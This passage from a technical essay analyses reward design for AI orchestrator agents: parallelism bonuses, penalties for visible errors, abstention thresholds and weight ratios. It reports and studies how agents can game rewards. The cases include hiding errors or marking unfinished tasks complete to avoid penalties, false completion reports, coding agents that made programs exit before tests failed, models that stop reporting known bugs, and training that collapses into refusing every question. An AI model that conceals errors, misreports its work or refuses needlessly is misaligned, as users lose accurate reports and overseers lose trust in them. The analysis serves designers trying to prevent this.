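| Three sub-agents, one after another | 19 | 19 |
| Three sub-agents in parallel | 17 | 10 |
| The same, plus five idle sub-agents with one step each | 22 | 10 |
| The longest branch split into branches of 5 and 4 steps | 17 | 6 |

Adding idle sub-agents or splitting the 4-step branch would leave the count at 10, because the 9-step branch would still determine when the stage ends. Only shortening the longest branch lowers the count, so the orchestrator has to find that branch and divide it. With a limit of 12 critical steps, the orchestrator could not finish this task alone, but it could with three sub-agents in parallel. The announcement of *Kimi K2.5* describes the measure as a way to create a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical.

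Like any limit based on elapsed time, a limit on critical steps doesn't penalize idle sub-agents or repeated work. If the orchestrator replaced the 9-step branch with three overlapping branches of 5 steps each, the total number of steps would rise from 17 to 23, while the number of critical steps would fall to 6. That may be worthwhile for a user in a hurry, but the number of critical steps would still be 6 if half the work were useless. A token budget that covers the sub-agents could discourage this waste.

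### What the Kimi results leave open

The Kimi Team also chose training tasks that favour parallel work. Some require searching many independent sources, and some require several lines of reasoning that the orchestrator combines later. Others involve analysing long documents or downloading files in large batches. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within the limits on steps and tool calls.

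So at least three parts of the training setup favoured delegation: the bonuses, the limit on critical steps and the tasks themselves. The team has published no ablation that removes one of these and keeps the others. On tasks that a single agent can't finish, even a reward for success alone would favour delegation, as long as some delegated runs succeeded. The bonuses may have been needed to produce the first of those successes, or they may only have sped up learning.

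The published comparisons instead test the whole system against Kimi K2.5 working as a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from many sources) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| The team's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The gains are large, but part of the gain on BrowseComp comes from avoiding an overfull context. A single agent that discarded its history whenever it grew too long reached 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the orchestrator. The team designed the third benchmark to reward parallel decomposition, so a large gap there is less surprising.

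The system with sub-agents can also do much more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take up to 100. Zhang warns that a benchmark that measures only success can't distinguish better coordination from more computation, and this warning applies here.

The time savings are harder to attribute to other causes. On WideSearch, the system with sub-agents reached a target score of 30% three times as fast as the single agent, and was 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. The orchestrator had evidently learned to divide at least this type of task usefully, but it is unknown how much of that skill came from the bonuses.

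### ParaManager's threshold

Yuan and colleagues reward parallel work only up to a threshold. ParaManager's reward is the sum of four terms, each worth at most 1: a correct answer, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. The diversity term has two halves:

- 0.5 if the orchestrator makes an average of at least 1.25 calls per round
- 0.5 if it uses at least three different tools, not counting the one that ends the run

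The threshold is low enough that a run of four rounds needs only five calls to reach it. Further calls earn nothing, so the orchestrator has no incentive to start dozens of sub-agents. The threshold also provides some of the benefit of annealing without a schedule. When all eight rollouts in a group meet it, they receive the same 0.5, which cancels out of the advantages. A bonus that grew with the number of sub-agents would continue to favour the rollout that started the most.

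But the threshold applies to every task, so on a task that needs only one call, the orchestrator has to make an unnecessary call or lose 0.5. Running Python code or a plain search is enough, because the formula counts calls rather than useful results, and Yuan and colleagues assign both a cost of zero. The formula has no equivalent of the Kimi finish term, so even a failed call counts towards the average.

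The sum also includes the bonuses when the answer is wrong. With full marks for formatting and efficiency, a wrong answer with parallel calls and three tools scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as a correct answer with serial calls and two tools (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3). This matters little if parallel calls also make answers more accurate, as they seem to have done here, but it could matter more on tasks that parallel work disrupts.

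Yuan and colleagues compared ParaManager with a version restricted to serial execution. Across eight benchmarks, the parallel version averaged 70.5% and the serial one 66.5%. On the four mathematics benchmarks they also measured tokens and time:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 76.5% | 46,801 | 660 seconds |
| Parallel | 82.3% | 55,063 | 529 seconds |

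The parallel version was 20% faster and used 18% more tokens. Its extra calls often checked the same result by a second method, which can raise accuracy without dividing the task. This experiment measures the value of parallel execution, not the effect of the bonus.

In a separate ablation, Yuan and colleagues removed the whole diversity term. Accuracy then stopped improving earlier and settled at a lower level, and the number of different tools per run dropped quickly. This is evidence that a bonus of this general kind can help when training an orchestrator. They did not remove the term's two halves separately, so the benefit may have come entirely from the half that rewards using several tools.

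The efficiency term limits delegation. Half of it keeps its full value while the calls in a run total no more than 8 cost units, then falls to zero at 16. Most agents count as 1 unit per call. Halving the target to 4 units lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by 3.1 points, while doubling it to 16 raised accuracy by only 0.8 points and used 13% more tokens. The bonus encourages delegation and the cost target discourages it, so the balance between them determines how much the orchestrator delegates.

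Training also changed how ParaManager divided calls among its three sub-agent models. Before training, it sent most calls to one of them. Afterwards, it split them almost equally, at 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as better use of the models' different strengths. The even split does avoid a failure that Zhang describes, in which the orchestrator sends nearly everything to one slightly better sub-agent. But choosing at random would produce about the same split, so the percentages alone don't show that ParaManager matched models to subtasks.

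### More agents at once, less time saved

Any bonus for parallel activity assumes that activity is a reasonable proxy for time saved or work done, but this assumption can fail. Suppose a search takes one agent eight minutes. Two agents that each search half of the sources finish in four minutes, while four agents that all run the same full search at once still take eight.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for ten existing models acting as orchestrators, without training them further. The benchmark has 400 examples across eight types of task, including batch downloads, finding the cause of software failures and writing long surveys. Every orchestrator used the same framework and pool of sub-agent models. The orchestrators could not call tools or answer by themselves, so they had to delegate, but they could run their sub-agents one at a time.

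*Parallelism rate* is the average number of sub-agents running at the same time. *Parallelism gain* is the time the work would take in series divided by the time it took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the ten models, but its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend on how the orchestrator structures the work, including whether it avoids repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

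Accuracy did not follow the parallelism rate either. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 across the eight tasks, ninth of the ten models, while GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 38.6. The comparison doesn't establish whether the bonus for starting sub-agents lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy. Kimi K2.5 is the only one of the models known to have been trained with such a bonus, but the others may have been too. It also learned to orchestrate in a different framework, where it could use tools itself, and it came second on two of the eight tasks, a treasure hunt and finding the cause of software failures, both of which test delegation. The results show that a model can run more sub-agents at once than its competitors without being faster or more accurate.

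Rewarding the parallelism gain directly would be better than rewarding the number of sub-agents, but it could still reward duplicate work. If the serial time includes everything the sub-agents did, four identical searches in parallel have a gain of 4, although they save the user no time. Zhang proposes comparing the running time with that of a serial baseline, which would give no credit for the duplicates, but the baseline requires extra runs that would slow training. Zhang also proposes measuring the share of sub-agent actions that are relevant to the task. This would expose idle and redundant sub-agents directly, but someone or something has to judge relevance, and an orchestrator rewarded on that judgement could learn to make useless work look relevant.

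## Penalties for errors the user sees

Any sub-agent can make mistakes, but most mistakes stay inside the system, where the orchestrator can repair them. A visible-error penalty reduces the reward for each mistake the user sees. The travel desk's reward subtracts 4 for each one, the same as for 16 steps.

### Where the charge applies

A designer can penalize the orchestrator when an error occurs, when the orchestrator detects it, or when it reaches the user, and the choice changes what the orchestrator learns.

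| The charge applies when | Travel desk example | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| An error occurs | The booking sub-agent's call to the airline fails | Avoiding calls that might fail, including useful ones |
| The orchestrator detects an error | A check finds the wrong date in a draft itinerary | Checking less |
| An error reaches the user | The traveller receives the wrong date | Checking before sending, asking, refusing, or hiding the error |

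RetroAgent's penalty for tool errors, which the next section covers, applies when an error occurs. If a booking sub-agent fails one time in five, a penalty of 4 per failure would reduce the reward by an average of 0.8 per booking call. The step penalty already penalizes retries.

Penalizing errors that the orchestrator detects is worse. Suppose one draft itinerary in ten has a wrong date, a check takes one step and a correction takes another. The extra steps lower the reward by 0.275 on average, but checking avoids an average penalty of 0.4, so it is worthwhile. If the formula also subtracted 4 for every error the orchestrator found, checking would no longer reduce the average penalty, and the best policy would be to send the itinerary without checking it.

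Designers set the largest penalties for errors that reach the user because those are the hardest to reverse. The orchestrator can retry a failed call, but it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day or a missed flight caused by a false departure time.

In training, though, the formula can only penalize errors that the grader detects. If the grader misses a wrong date that reaches the traveller, the orchestrator receives no penalty for it.

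### Two published formulas

Paul (2026), in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, gives conduct its own terms:

reward = w₁ × success + w₂ × verifier score + w₃ × compliance − w₄ × unsupported claims − w₅ × tokens ÷ 1,000 − w₆ × latency ÷ 1,000

Separate weights let a designer penalize a false statement far more than a slow answer. Paul gives no values for the weights and does not test the terms one by one, so the results do not show what the error terms do. The trained controller configures a single frozen agent rather than delegating work. It picks one of 729 configurations, which set options such as how much the agent plans and whether it checks its answer.

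Paul measures unsupported claims by word overlap, and only on tasks that involve looking up text. A wrong departure time would barely change this measure or PFedMA's quality score. Word overlap could also count a correct paraphrase as unsupported.

The other formula comes from SURE-Act, a controller that Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained to steer a frozen tool-using agent. At each decision point it chooses whether the agent should ask the user, look something up, make a change it can undo, or make one it can't. It picks the action with the highest predicted utility:

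utility = chance of success − λ × cost − η × chance of a critical error

A critical error occurs when the environment accepts an irreversible action without the required authorization. The success and critical-error terms both have a weight of 1, so a critical error cancels a success.

Ordinary logs record only the outcome of the action an agent took. To find out what the other actions would have led to, Liu, Jiao and colleagues copied the environment once for each allowed action at 1,036 decision points. In each copy, they forced one action for one turn and let the frozen agent finish the task. The controller learned to predict and rank the actions from the resulting 3,115 counterfactual outcomes, through supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

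SURE-Act raised the average benchmark score, but critical errors became more common in every evaluation of the final system that has separate figures for them. Liu, Jiao and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as one in competence, not safety. The risk term may have had so little effect because the critical-error rate in the training data varied only between 3.4% and 4.8% across types of first action. The rate was lower after irreversible changes (3.7%) than after lookups (4.8%). These averages cover somewhat different decision points, but a term that varies this little can rarely change which action is chosen. One likely reason for the small variation is that each action was forced for only one turn, and the frozen agent could still make the critical error later.

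No published ablation seems to isolate a visible-error penalty in a trained orchestrator. The nearest test is in SURE-Act, which is not an orchestrator, where halving or doubling η made no detectable difference to the utility of the controller's choices. PFedMA's main ablations left its penalty for wrong answers in place. Liu and colleagues removed reward terms from E³-Orch and found that dropping the cost term raised token cost by 24% to 82% with little loss of performance, but they did not test a visible-error penalty. The evidence below therefore comes from arithmetic and from models that are not orchestrators.

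### When acting beats abstaining

Suppose the travel desk's orchestrator can book now, with a chance *p* of being right, or hand the request back to the traveller and earn 0. A correct booking earns 10. A wrong one earns no bonus and loses 4. Booking is worth 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 4, so it beats abstaining when *p* is above 4 ÷ 14, about 29%. For a success bonus *S* and an error penalty *V*, the rule is:

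*p* > *V* ÷ (*S* + *V*)

The orchestrator can also ask a question first. If a question takes one step and raises the chance of a correct booking by Δ, it adds Δ(*S* + *V*) to the expected reward and subtracts 0.25. The table shows both thresholds for a bonus of 10, ignoring milestones.

| Error penalty | Book rather than abstain if the chance of being right exceeds | Ask first if the question adds more than |
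|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 9% | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 29% | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 50% | 1.25 points |
| 30 | 75% | 0.6 points |
| 90 | 90% | 0.25 points |

With no penalty for errors, the orchestrator should book however small its chance of being right. With a penalty of 90, it should ask about almost anything, and refuse if it is still only 85% sure after asking. Only the step penalty discourages questions, but the designers set it to save computing time, and it doesn't reflect the traveller's patience.

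The rule assumes that a run that makes a mistake also loses the bonus. But in the first travel desk table, one run sent a wrong message, still passed the final check and kept 6 of its 10 points. If a run can keep the bonus despite an error, a penalty smaller than the bonus never makes refusing better than making that error, though it still gives the orchestrator more reason to check.

The orchestrator also needs a way to abstain. If every run ends either right or wrong, standard GRPO gives the same advantages for rewards of 10 and −4 as for 10 and 0, so the penalty has no effect.

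*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes the same rule for evaluations, but sets the confidence threshold *t* first and derives the penalty from it. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3. The travel desk's penalty of 0.4 is lenient for a business whose mistakes strand people, since the orchestrator raises its expected score by booking even when it is only 30% sure.

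Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions, but stating it may not be enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that the penalty for a mistake would be up to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and their error rates barely changed.

### What training does to the threshold

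Training on the penalty works better, unless the penalty is too large. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a mistake. With λ at 0, the model always answered and was wrong about 15% of the time. With λ between 1 and 5, mistakes fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones in that range, and on every puzzle when λ was 20.

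The change was milder for a larger model on competition-style mathematics problems. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems.

Training can lead a model to refuse every question even when answering some would earn more reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when answering every question would lose reward on average. The pressure to abstain on hard questions spills over to easy ones because the same parameters govern both. Once the model rarely answers, few rollouts contain an answer, so training gets little evidence that answering can earn reward. In the paper's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten updates to stop answering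 questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero during this collapse, so the training curve looks like progress.

GRPO also changes the threshold. In a group of four where one rollout books and three abstain, the booking gets an advantage of 1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whatever the bonus and penalty are. So the effective threshold in such groups is 50%, as Che and colleagues point out. An orchestrator with a 40% chance of being right gains 1.6 on average by booking, but the average advantage is −0.35, so training discourages the booking. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the intended sign of the average advantage.

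*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for refusing that depends on how often an earlier version of the model answered each question correctly. It then subtracts a penalty meant to stop the policy from collapsing. Che and colleagues instead leave abstention out of training. Their model always answers and reports a confidence *c*, which earns a reward of 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of being right. A rule outside the model then withholds answers below a chosen confidence, so an operator can change the threshold without retraining.

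Some independent evidence supports having a separate model decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, varied three features of reinforcement learning with an error penalty and found no consistent gain. A separate model that decided which answers to release did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Compared with filtering by the original model's own confidence, it released more answers (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second dataset, the separate model scored worse than never answering.

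Constant refusal can also come from a broken check. When Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained controllers for airline and retail tasks in another environment, the controllers handed off to a human at all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers had cut off each training run after a few turns, and the environment scored unfinished runs as zero. Handing off was the only action that ended a run properly, so only handing off could score above zero.

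### An agent that learned to ask

Curuksu (2024), in *Policy optimization to align the fidelity and efficiency of reasoning agents*, trained an assistant at Amazon Web Services to work out which of six things a simulated user wanted. A correct guess earned 5, a wrong guess lost 5, a request for clarification earned 0, and every step cost 1. (Asking for relevant or irrelevant details earned or lost another 5.)

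A wrong guess did not end the dialogue, so the user sent another message whether the assistant guessed wrong or asked. If that message settles the matter, asking first earns a total reward of 3, while guessing first earns an expected 6*p* − 2, where *p* is the chance that the guess is right. Guessing is better only when *p* is above 83%, so the formula gives the assistant good reason to ask when a request is ambiguous.

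The assistant did learn to fall back on asking for clarification, but the results suggest that this was not a flaw. It succeeded in 68% of the first 5,000 dialogues and 99% of the last 5,000. Successful dialogues shortened from more than four steps to between 1.0 and 2.3, depending on the request, so they could have contained few needless questions. In some dialogues, the assistant used a single turn to ask for both clarification and a detail it would need anyway.

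In a separate experiment, Curuksu kept a language model frozen and added a running record of its past rewards to its prompt. After ten rounds, almost all the fallback questions came from two of the six requests. One of these included the prompt "Calculate the result of the expression 5 plus 5 plus 10", which was meant for a code interpreter, but no assistant could have told it apart from a nearly identical prompt meant for a calculator.

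However, the simulation made asking easy. In the experiment with the frozen model, each question produced a new phrasing of the same request, and nobody lost patience. The same habit would be a fault if an orchestrator asked the traveller for a date already in the calendar, but neither reward would distinguish the two cases. An agent can also ask too rarely. SURE-Act chose to ask at only 0.36% of decisions, although asking was often the best choice.

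### Paying for silence

Suppose the travel desk has booked the wrong night at a hotel. If the orchestrator tells the traveller, the grader records a visible error and subtracts 4. If the orchestrator says nothing and the grader misses the mistake, there is no penalty. The formula therefore rewards silence, even though the traveller most needs an early warning.

The orchestrator could respond to this incentive by leaving a sub-agent's error message out of its summary, marking an unfinished subtask as complete, or choosing sub-agents that rarely report problems. These are inferences from the formula, and nobody seems to have measured an orchestrator learning to hide errors because of a visible-error penalty. The coding agents that learned to make a program exit before a test could fail did hide evidence of failure, but they did it to earn a success bonus.

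The closest controlled test is in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which trained single models to judge whether a program was correct. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward *b* with no check. A bug report earned *r*, but only if it included an input that made the program fail. If a fraction *p* of reports pass this check, reporting earns *pr* on average and approving earns *b*. One coding model started with *p* at 0.735, so a valid report had to earn at least 1.36 times as much as an unchecked approval for reporting to be the better choice.

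The results mostly matched this arithmetic. Across two code models, a logic task and a mathematics task, honesty never collapsed in a run where *pr* was greater than *b*. It usually collapsed when *pr* was below *b*, although some models slightly below that point stayed honest because practice improved their reports in time. On one version of the logic task, a simple classifier fitted before training could still read the right verdict from the internal state of a model that had stopped reporting it, so the model seems to have kept the information but stopped acting on it. An orchestrator faces a similar choice whenever approving a sub-agent's work earns reward without a check.

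Models disclose their failures unreliably even when the reward ignores disclosure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught a small model to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles, then trained it 20 times with GRPO on success alone, changing only the random seed. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and half the runs ended above the starting rate. In 9% to 28% of failures, the model claimed that its wrong answer was right.

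GRPO itself somewhat discourages these admissions. An honest failure report appears only in a failed rollout, so its words get a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group succeeds. When Feng and colleagues shielded those words from this signal in three pairs of runs, disclosure rose by an average of 19 points. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding made the runs more consistent. Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed answers did make them more consistent, but it somewhat lowered the small model's success rate.

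In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used *OverclaimBench* to measure false completion reports in current coding agents. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared the models' final reports with their tool calls. The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

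Six of the models also ran with instructions to use sub-agents. They covered more files, but a large majority of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The companies' training rewards are not public, so these results show that the behaviour occurs but not what causes it.

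*Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a group of agents through training on a collective reward. The agents continued to recognize unsafe situations, but they reported to humans less in two of three test scenarios, though reporting later recovered in one of the two. *Avalon-M1* hypothesizes that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the group. Many orchestrator rewards also lack a term for such reporting.

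### Charging less for a disclosed error

Let *d* be the chance that the grader catches an error the orchestrator hasn't disclosed. If the penalty is 4 whether the error is disclosed or caught, disclosure reduces the reward by 4 and silence reduces it by 4*d* on average, so silence gives a higher average reward unless the grader catches everything. A designer can change this by making the penalty depend on disclosure. In the table, *d* is 30%, and the error is assumed to forfeit the success bonus whether or not it is disclosed or caught.

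| Penalty if disclosed | Penalty if caught undisclosed | Average cost of silence | Better choice after an error | Chance of being right needed to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 | Silence | 11% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | Disclosure | 9% |
| 4 | 14 | 4.2 | Disclosure | 29% |

The first row shows that concealment also weakens the penalty's original purpose. An orchestrator that can hide most of its errors needs to be only 11% sure before it books. Lowering the penalty for disclosed errors produces honest reports but further weakens the incentive to avoid errors, so the orchestrator can be careless and apologize. Keeping the original penalty for disclosed errors and raising it for hidden ones keeps the orchestrator both honest and cautious. However, a false alarm from the grader now lowers an honest run's reward by 14.

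These penalties are too small to make disclosure the better choice if a hidden error also gets past the success check. An orchestrator that stays silent then earns the bonus of 10 in the 70% of cases that the grader misses, and the penalty for a caught error would have to exceed about 37 for disclosure to earn more on average.

A positive reward for disclosure has a different risk. When the reward was three times the level at which honest reporting became worthwhile, both of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An orchestrator might similarly report problems that don't exist, or cause small ones in order to confess them. A disclosed error should therefore always carry a net penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding honest reports generously early in training, then lowering the reward once the model is good enough at producing valid ones.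 On one logic task, this kept the model at least 67% honest at the lower reward, while models trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

Raising *d* reduces the need for large penalties. This is easier in training than in real use, because a designer can plant errors in the sub-agents' results and know exactly which ones the orchestrator should have caught or disclosed. Comparing the final report with the tool calls, including the sub-agents' calls, as Smyth and colleagues do, could also catch false completion claims, although penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to avoid detection. The orchestrator keeps its incentive to check if the penalty applies only to errors the grader finds in the delivered result, and not to those the orchestrator finds and repairs first.

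## Setting the relative sizes of the terms

A 4-point penalty for a visible error can be heavy or light, depending on the other weights. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter. Each ratio sets how much of one thing the designer cares about can be traded for another.

### Weights as exchange rates

At the travel desk, the penalty for one visible error equals the penalty for 16 steps. The reward for a success offsets 40 steps, and the reward for a milestone offsets four. Designers can judge these comparisons more easily than the raw numbers. Few people have a view on whether a wrong departure time should carry a 4-point penalty, but most would accept more than 16 extra steps to keep a traveller from missing a flight. If a step costs the company 10 cents, the penalty for that mistake is equivalent to $1.60 and the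 reward for a completed trip to $4.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes money as the unit for the rewards of self-driving cars. It also sets out eight checks for flaws in a reward function and applies them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Two of the checks reveal when the exchange rates between reward terms differ from what the designer intended.

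One check is for overlapping terms. A driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice. At the travel desk, a booking for the wrong date loses the success bonus and one milestone and also incurs the error penalty, so it scores 15 points lower than a correct booking, rather than 4. The other check is for missing terms, because omitting a term gives it a weight of zero. The travel desk's formula has no term for the traveller's time, so a question that takes the traveller an hour to answer lowers the reward no more than one that takes a second.

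### Ranking complete rollouts

People find it hard to score rollouts consistently, but they can often say which of two is better. Knox and colleagues therefore check whether a reward ranks complete rollouts in the same order as people would. They compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine published driving rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

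The same test works for an orchestrator:

1. Write down a handful of complete rollouts, with the number of steps, milestones and errors in each.
2. Rank them by preference without looking at their scores.
3. Turn each neighbouring pair in the ranking into an inequality between the weights.
4. Check the current weights against the inequalities and change the ones that fail.

The table lists five invented rollouts from best to worst, as a travel company might rank them. The "revised" column uses the weights derived in the rest of this example.

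| Rollout | Milestones | Steps | Visible errors | Current score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the trip directly | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 9.2 |
| Books it after six needless cancellations | 9 | 20 | 0 | 14 | 8.6 |
| Hands the request back at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Books it but sends the wrong departure time | 3 | 12 | 1 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Books nothing but confirms the trip | 2 | 20 | 1 | −7 | −13.2 |

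Let *S* be the success bonus, *M* the reward for a milestone, *c* the step penalty and *V* the error penalty. The four neighbouring pairs, from top to bottom, require:

- *M* < 2*c*
- *S* + 9*M* > 19*c*
- *V* > *S* + 3*M* − 11*c*
- *S* + *M* + 8*c* > 0

The current weights satisfy the second and fourth inequalities but not the first and third. The first fails because a milestone adds 1 and two steps subtract only 0.5, so the agent gains reward by cancelling and rebooking. The third requires an error penalty above 10.25, because the company would rather hand a request back than send someone to the airport at the wrong time. The designer could satisfy all four inequalities by lowering *M* to 0.4 and raising *V* to 9, while keeping *S* at 10 and *c* at 0.25. One visible error would then subtract as much reward as 36 steps.

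With more terms and more rollouts, a linear-programming solver can find weights that satisfy every inequality or show that none exist. Knowing that none exist is also useful. Suppose the designer adds the run that skips payment, which passes the success check in seven steps, and ranks it below the honest run of eight steps. Both runs reach the same milestones, so the inequality reduces to *c* < 0. No positive step penalty can satisfy it, and the designer has to repair the success check instead.

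Training logs are a good source of rollouts for the list. When a trained policy does something undesirable, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring both the original run and a version with only the undesirable part removed. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

### How much risk the weights allow

A ranking of finished rollouts leaves a lot open. In the example, any error penalty above 8.45 satisfies the inequalities once *M* is 0.4. To narrow the range, Knox and colleagues use gambles. They take a safe outcome, a good outcome and a bad outcome, and calculate the chance of success *p* at which the reward makes the gamble and the safe outcome equally good:

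score of the safe outcome = *p* × score of the good outcome + (1 − *p*) × score of the bad outcome

For driving, the safe outcome is staying parked, the good one is arriving and the bad one is crashing halfway. All nine rewards gave driving a higher expected score than staying parked, even at crash rates higher than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the most cautious reward, driving still scored higher at about 2,000 times that teenager's estimated crash rate. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. These figures come from the reward formulas rather than the behaviour of trained cars.

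At the travel desk, the safe outcome is handing the request back, which scores −0.25. A correct booking in eight steps scores 11. A booking for the wrong date in eight steps still earns two milestones, for holding a reservation and sending an itinerary, so under the original weights it scores 2 − 2 − 4 = −4. Booking and handing back have the same expected score when *p* is 25%. (The earlier figure of 29% left out steps and milestones.) The original weights therefore favor booking unless the orchestrator gets at least three trips wrong for every one it gets right.

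The revised weights raise the confidence threshold for booking only to 51%. For the orchestrator to book only when it is at least 95% sure, the error penalty would have to be about 179, which is equivalent to more than 700 steps and nearly 18 times the success bonus. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle-solving model stopped answering altogether when the penalty for a mistake was 20 times the reward for a correct answer, so training with a penalty of 179 from the start might teach the orchestrator to refuse everything.

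Knox and colleagues anticipate this objection. A heavy collision penalty can teach a car that drives badly not to drive at all, which is correct but useless. They suggest setting the true weight according to the risk that people would accept, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the policy improves. The Kimi Team anneals in the opposite direction, shrinking its extra weights to zero. Knox and colleagues' suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it.

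### The weights in RetroAgent

Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, publish enough of their reward to work out its exchange rates. They trained a single 4-billion-parameter agent to plan chemical syntheses. It starts from a target molecule and works backwards, one reaction at a time, until every ingredient is something a laboratory can buy. A second model proposes reactions when the agent calls it. The reward for a run is:

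- 1 − call penalty − depth penalty − 0.05 per faulty turn, if the agent completes a route
- −1.5, if it never makes a valid tool call
- −1, if it fails in any other way

The call penalty is 0.02 for each call to the second model after the first 20, up to 0.3. The depth penalty is the same for each reaction step beyond 20 along the longest path of the route. A turn is faulty if it contains a tool error or no valid tool call.

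One faulty turn therefore reduces the reward as much as 2.5 extra model calls. Calls after the 35th don't reduce it further. The gap between an ordinary failure and a perfect success is 2 points, equal to the penalty for 40 faulty turns.

The penalty for faulty turns has no maximum, so a success can score below a failure, which the caps on the other two penalties seem to prevent. The environment limits routes to 30 reaction steps, which keeps the depth penalty to 0.2. A success with the largest possible values of those two penalties therefore starts from 0.5, and 30 faulty turns bring it down to −1, the same as a failure. If the depth penalty could reach its cap of 0.3, 28 would be enough. A short route with no other penalty reaches −1 after 40 faulty turns. Since a failed run loses nothing for faulty turns, an agent that had made 41 of them would score higher by not finishing.

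An agent is unlikely to get that far. Training runs could last up to 90 turns, but the environment stops a run that makes no progress for several turns in a row, and the average run near the end of training took about 27 turns. Capping the third penalty at 0.3 would still remove the problem with no downside, because every successful run would then score at least 0.2.

The gamble test also applies here. A success without faulty turns earns between 0.5 and 1, and a failure earns −1. A cheap search plan that earns 1 when it succeeds therefore has the same expected reward as an expensive one that earns 0.5, even if it succeeds only 75% as often. This limit is looser than Uno-Orchestra's, which requires a cheap plan to succeed at least 90% as often.

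### How training changes the weights

So far the weights have meant what the formula implies. GRPO changes this when it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Suppose four rollouts of one task all fail without reaching a milestone, after 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each one's reward is −*c* times its number of steps. The mean is −10*c*, and the standard deviation is *c* times the standard deviation of the step counts, which is 4.47. In the advantage for the 4-step run, *c* cancels:

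(−4*c* + 10*c*) ÷ 4.47*c* = 6 ÷ 4.47 = 1.34

The four advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the step penalty is 0.25 or a millionth of that. Because success doesn't vary within the group, the step penalty alone determines the update, which favours failing sooner.

The exchange rates stay the same within a group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by one number can't change how many steps an error is worth. But a step can count for more in one group than in another. If the 12-step rollout had succeeded, the standard deviation would have been 4.18, mostly because of the success bonus. With a penalty of 0.25 per step, one step would then change the advantage by 0.06, compared with 0.22 when every rollout fails. With a penalty of 0.0025, one step would change it by 0.0006, still compared with 0.22 when every rollout fails, a ratio of nearly 400.

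Groups in which every attempt fails can dominate early training. When an orchestrator succeeds 5% of the time, they make up about 81% of groups of four. If the reward includes a step penalty, each of these groups pushes the orchestrator at full strength to fail in fewer steps.

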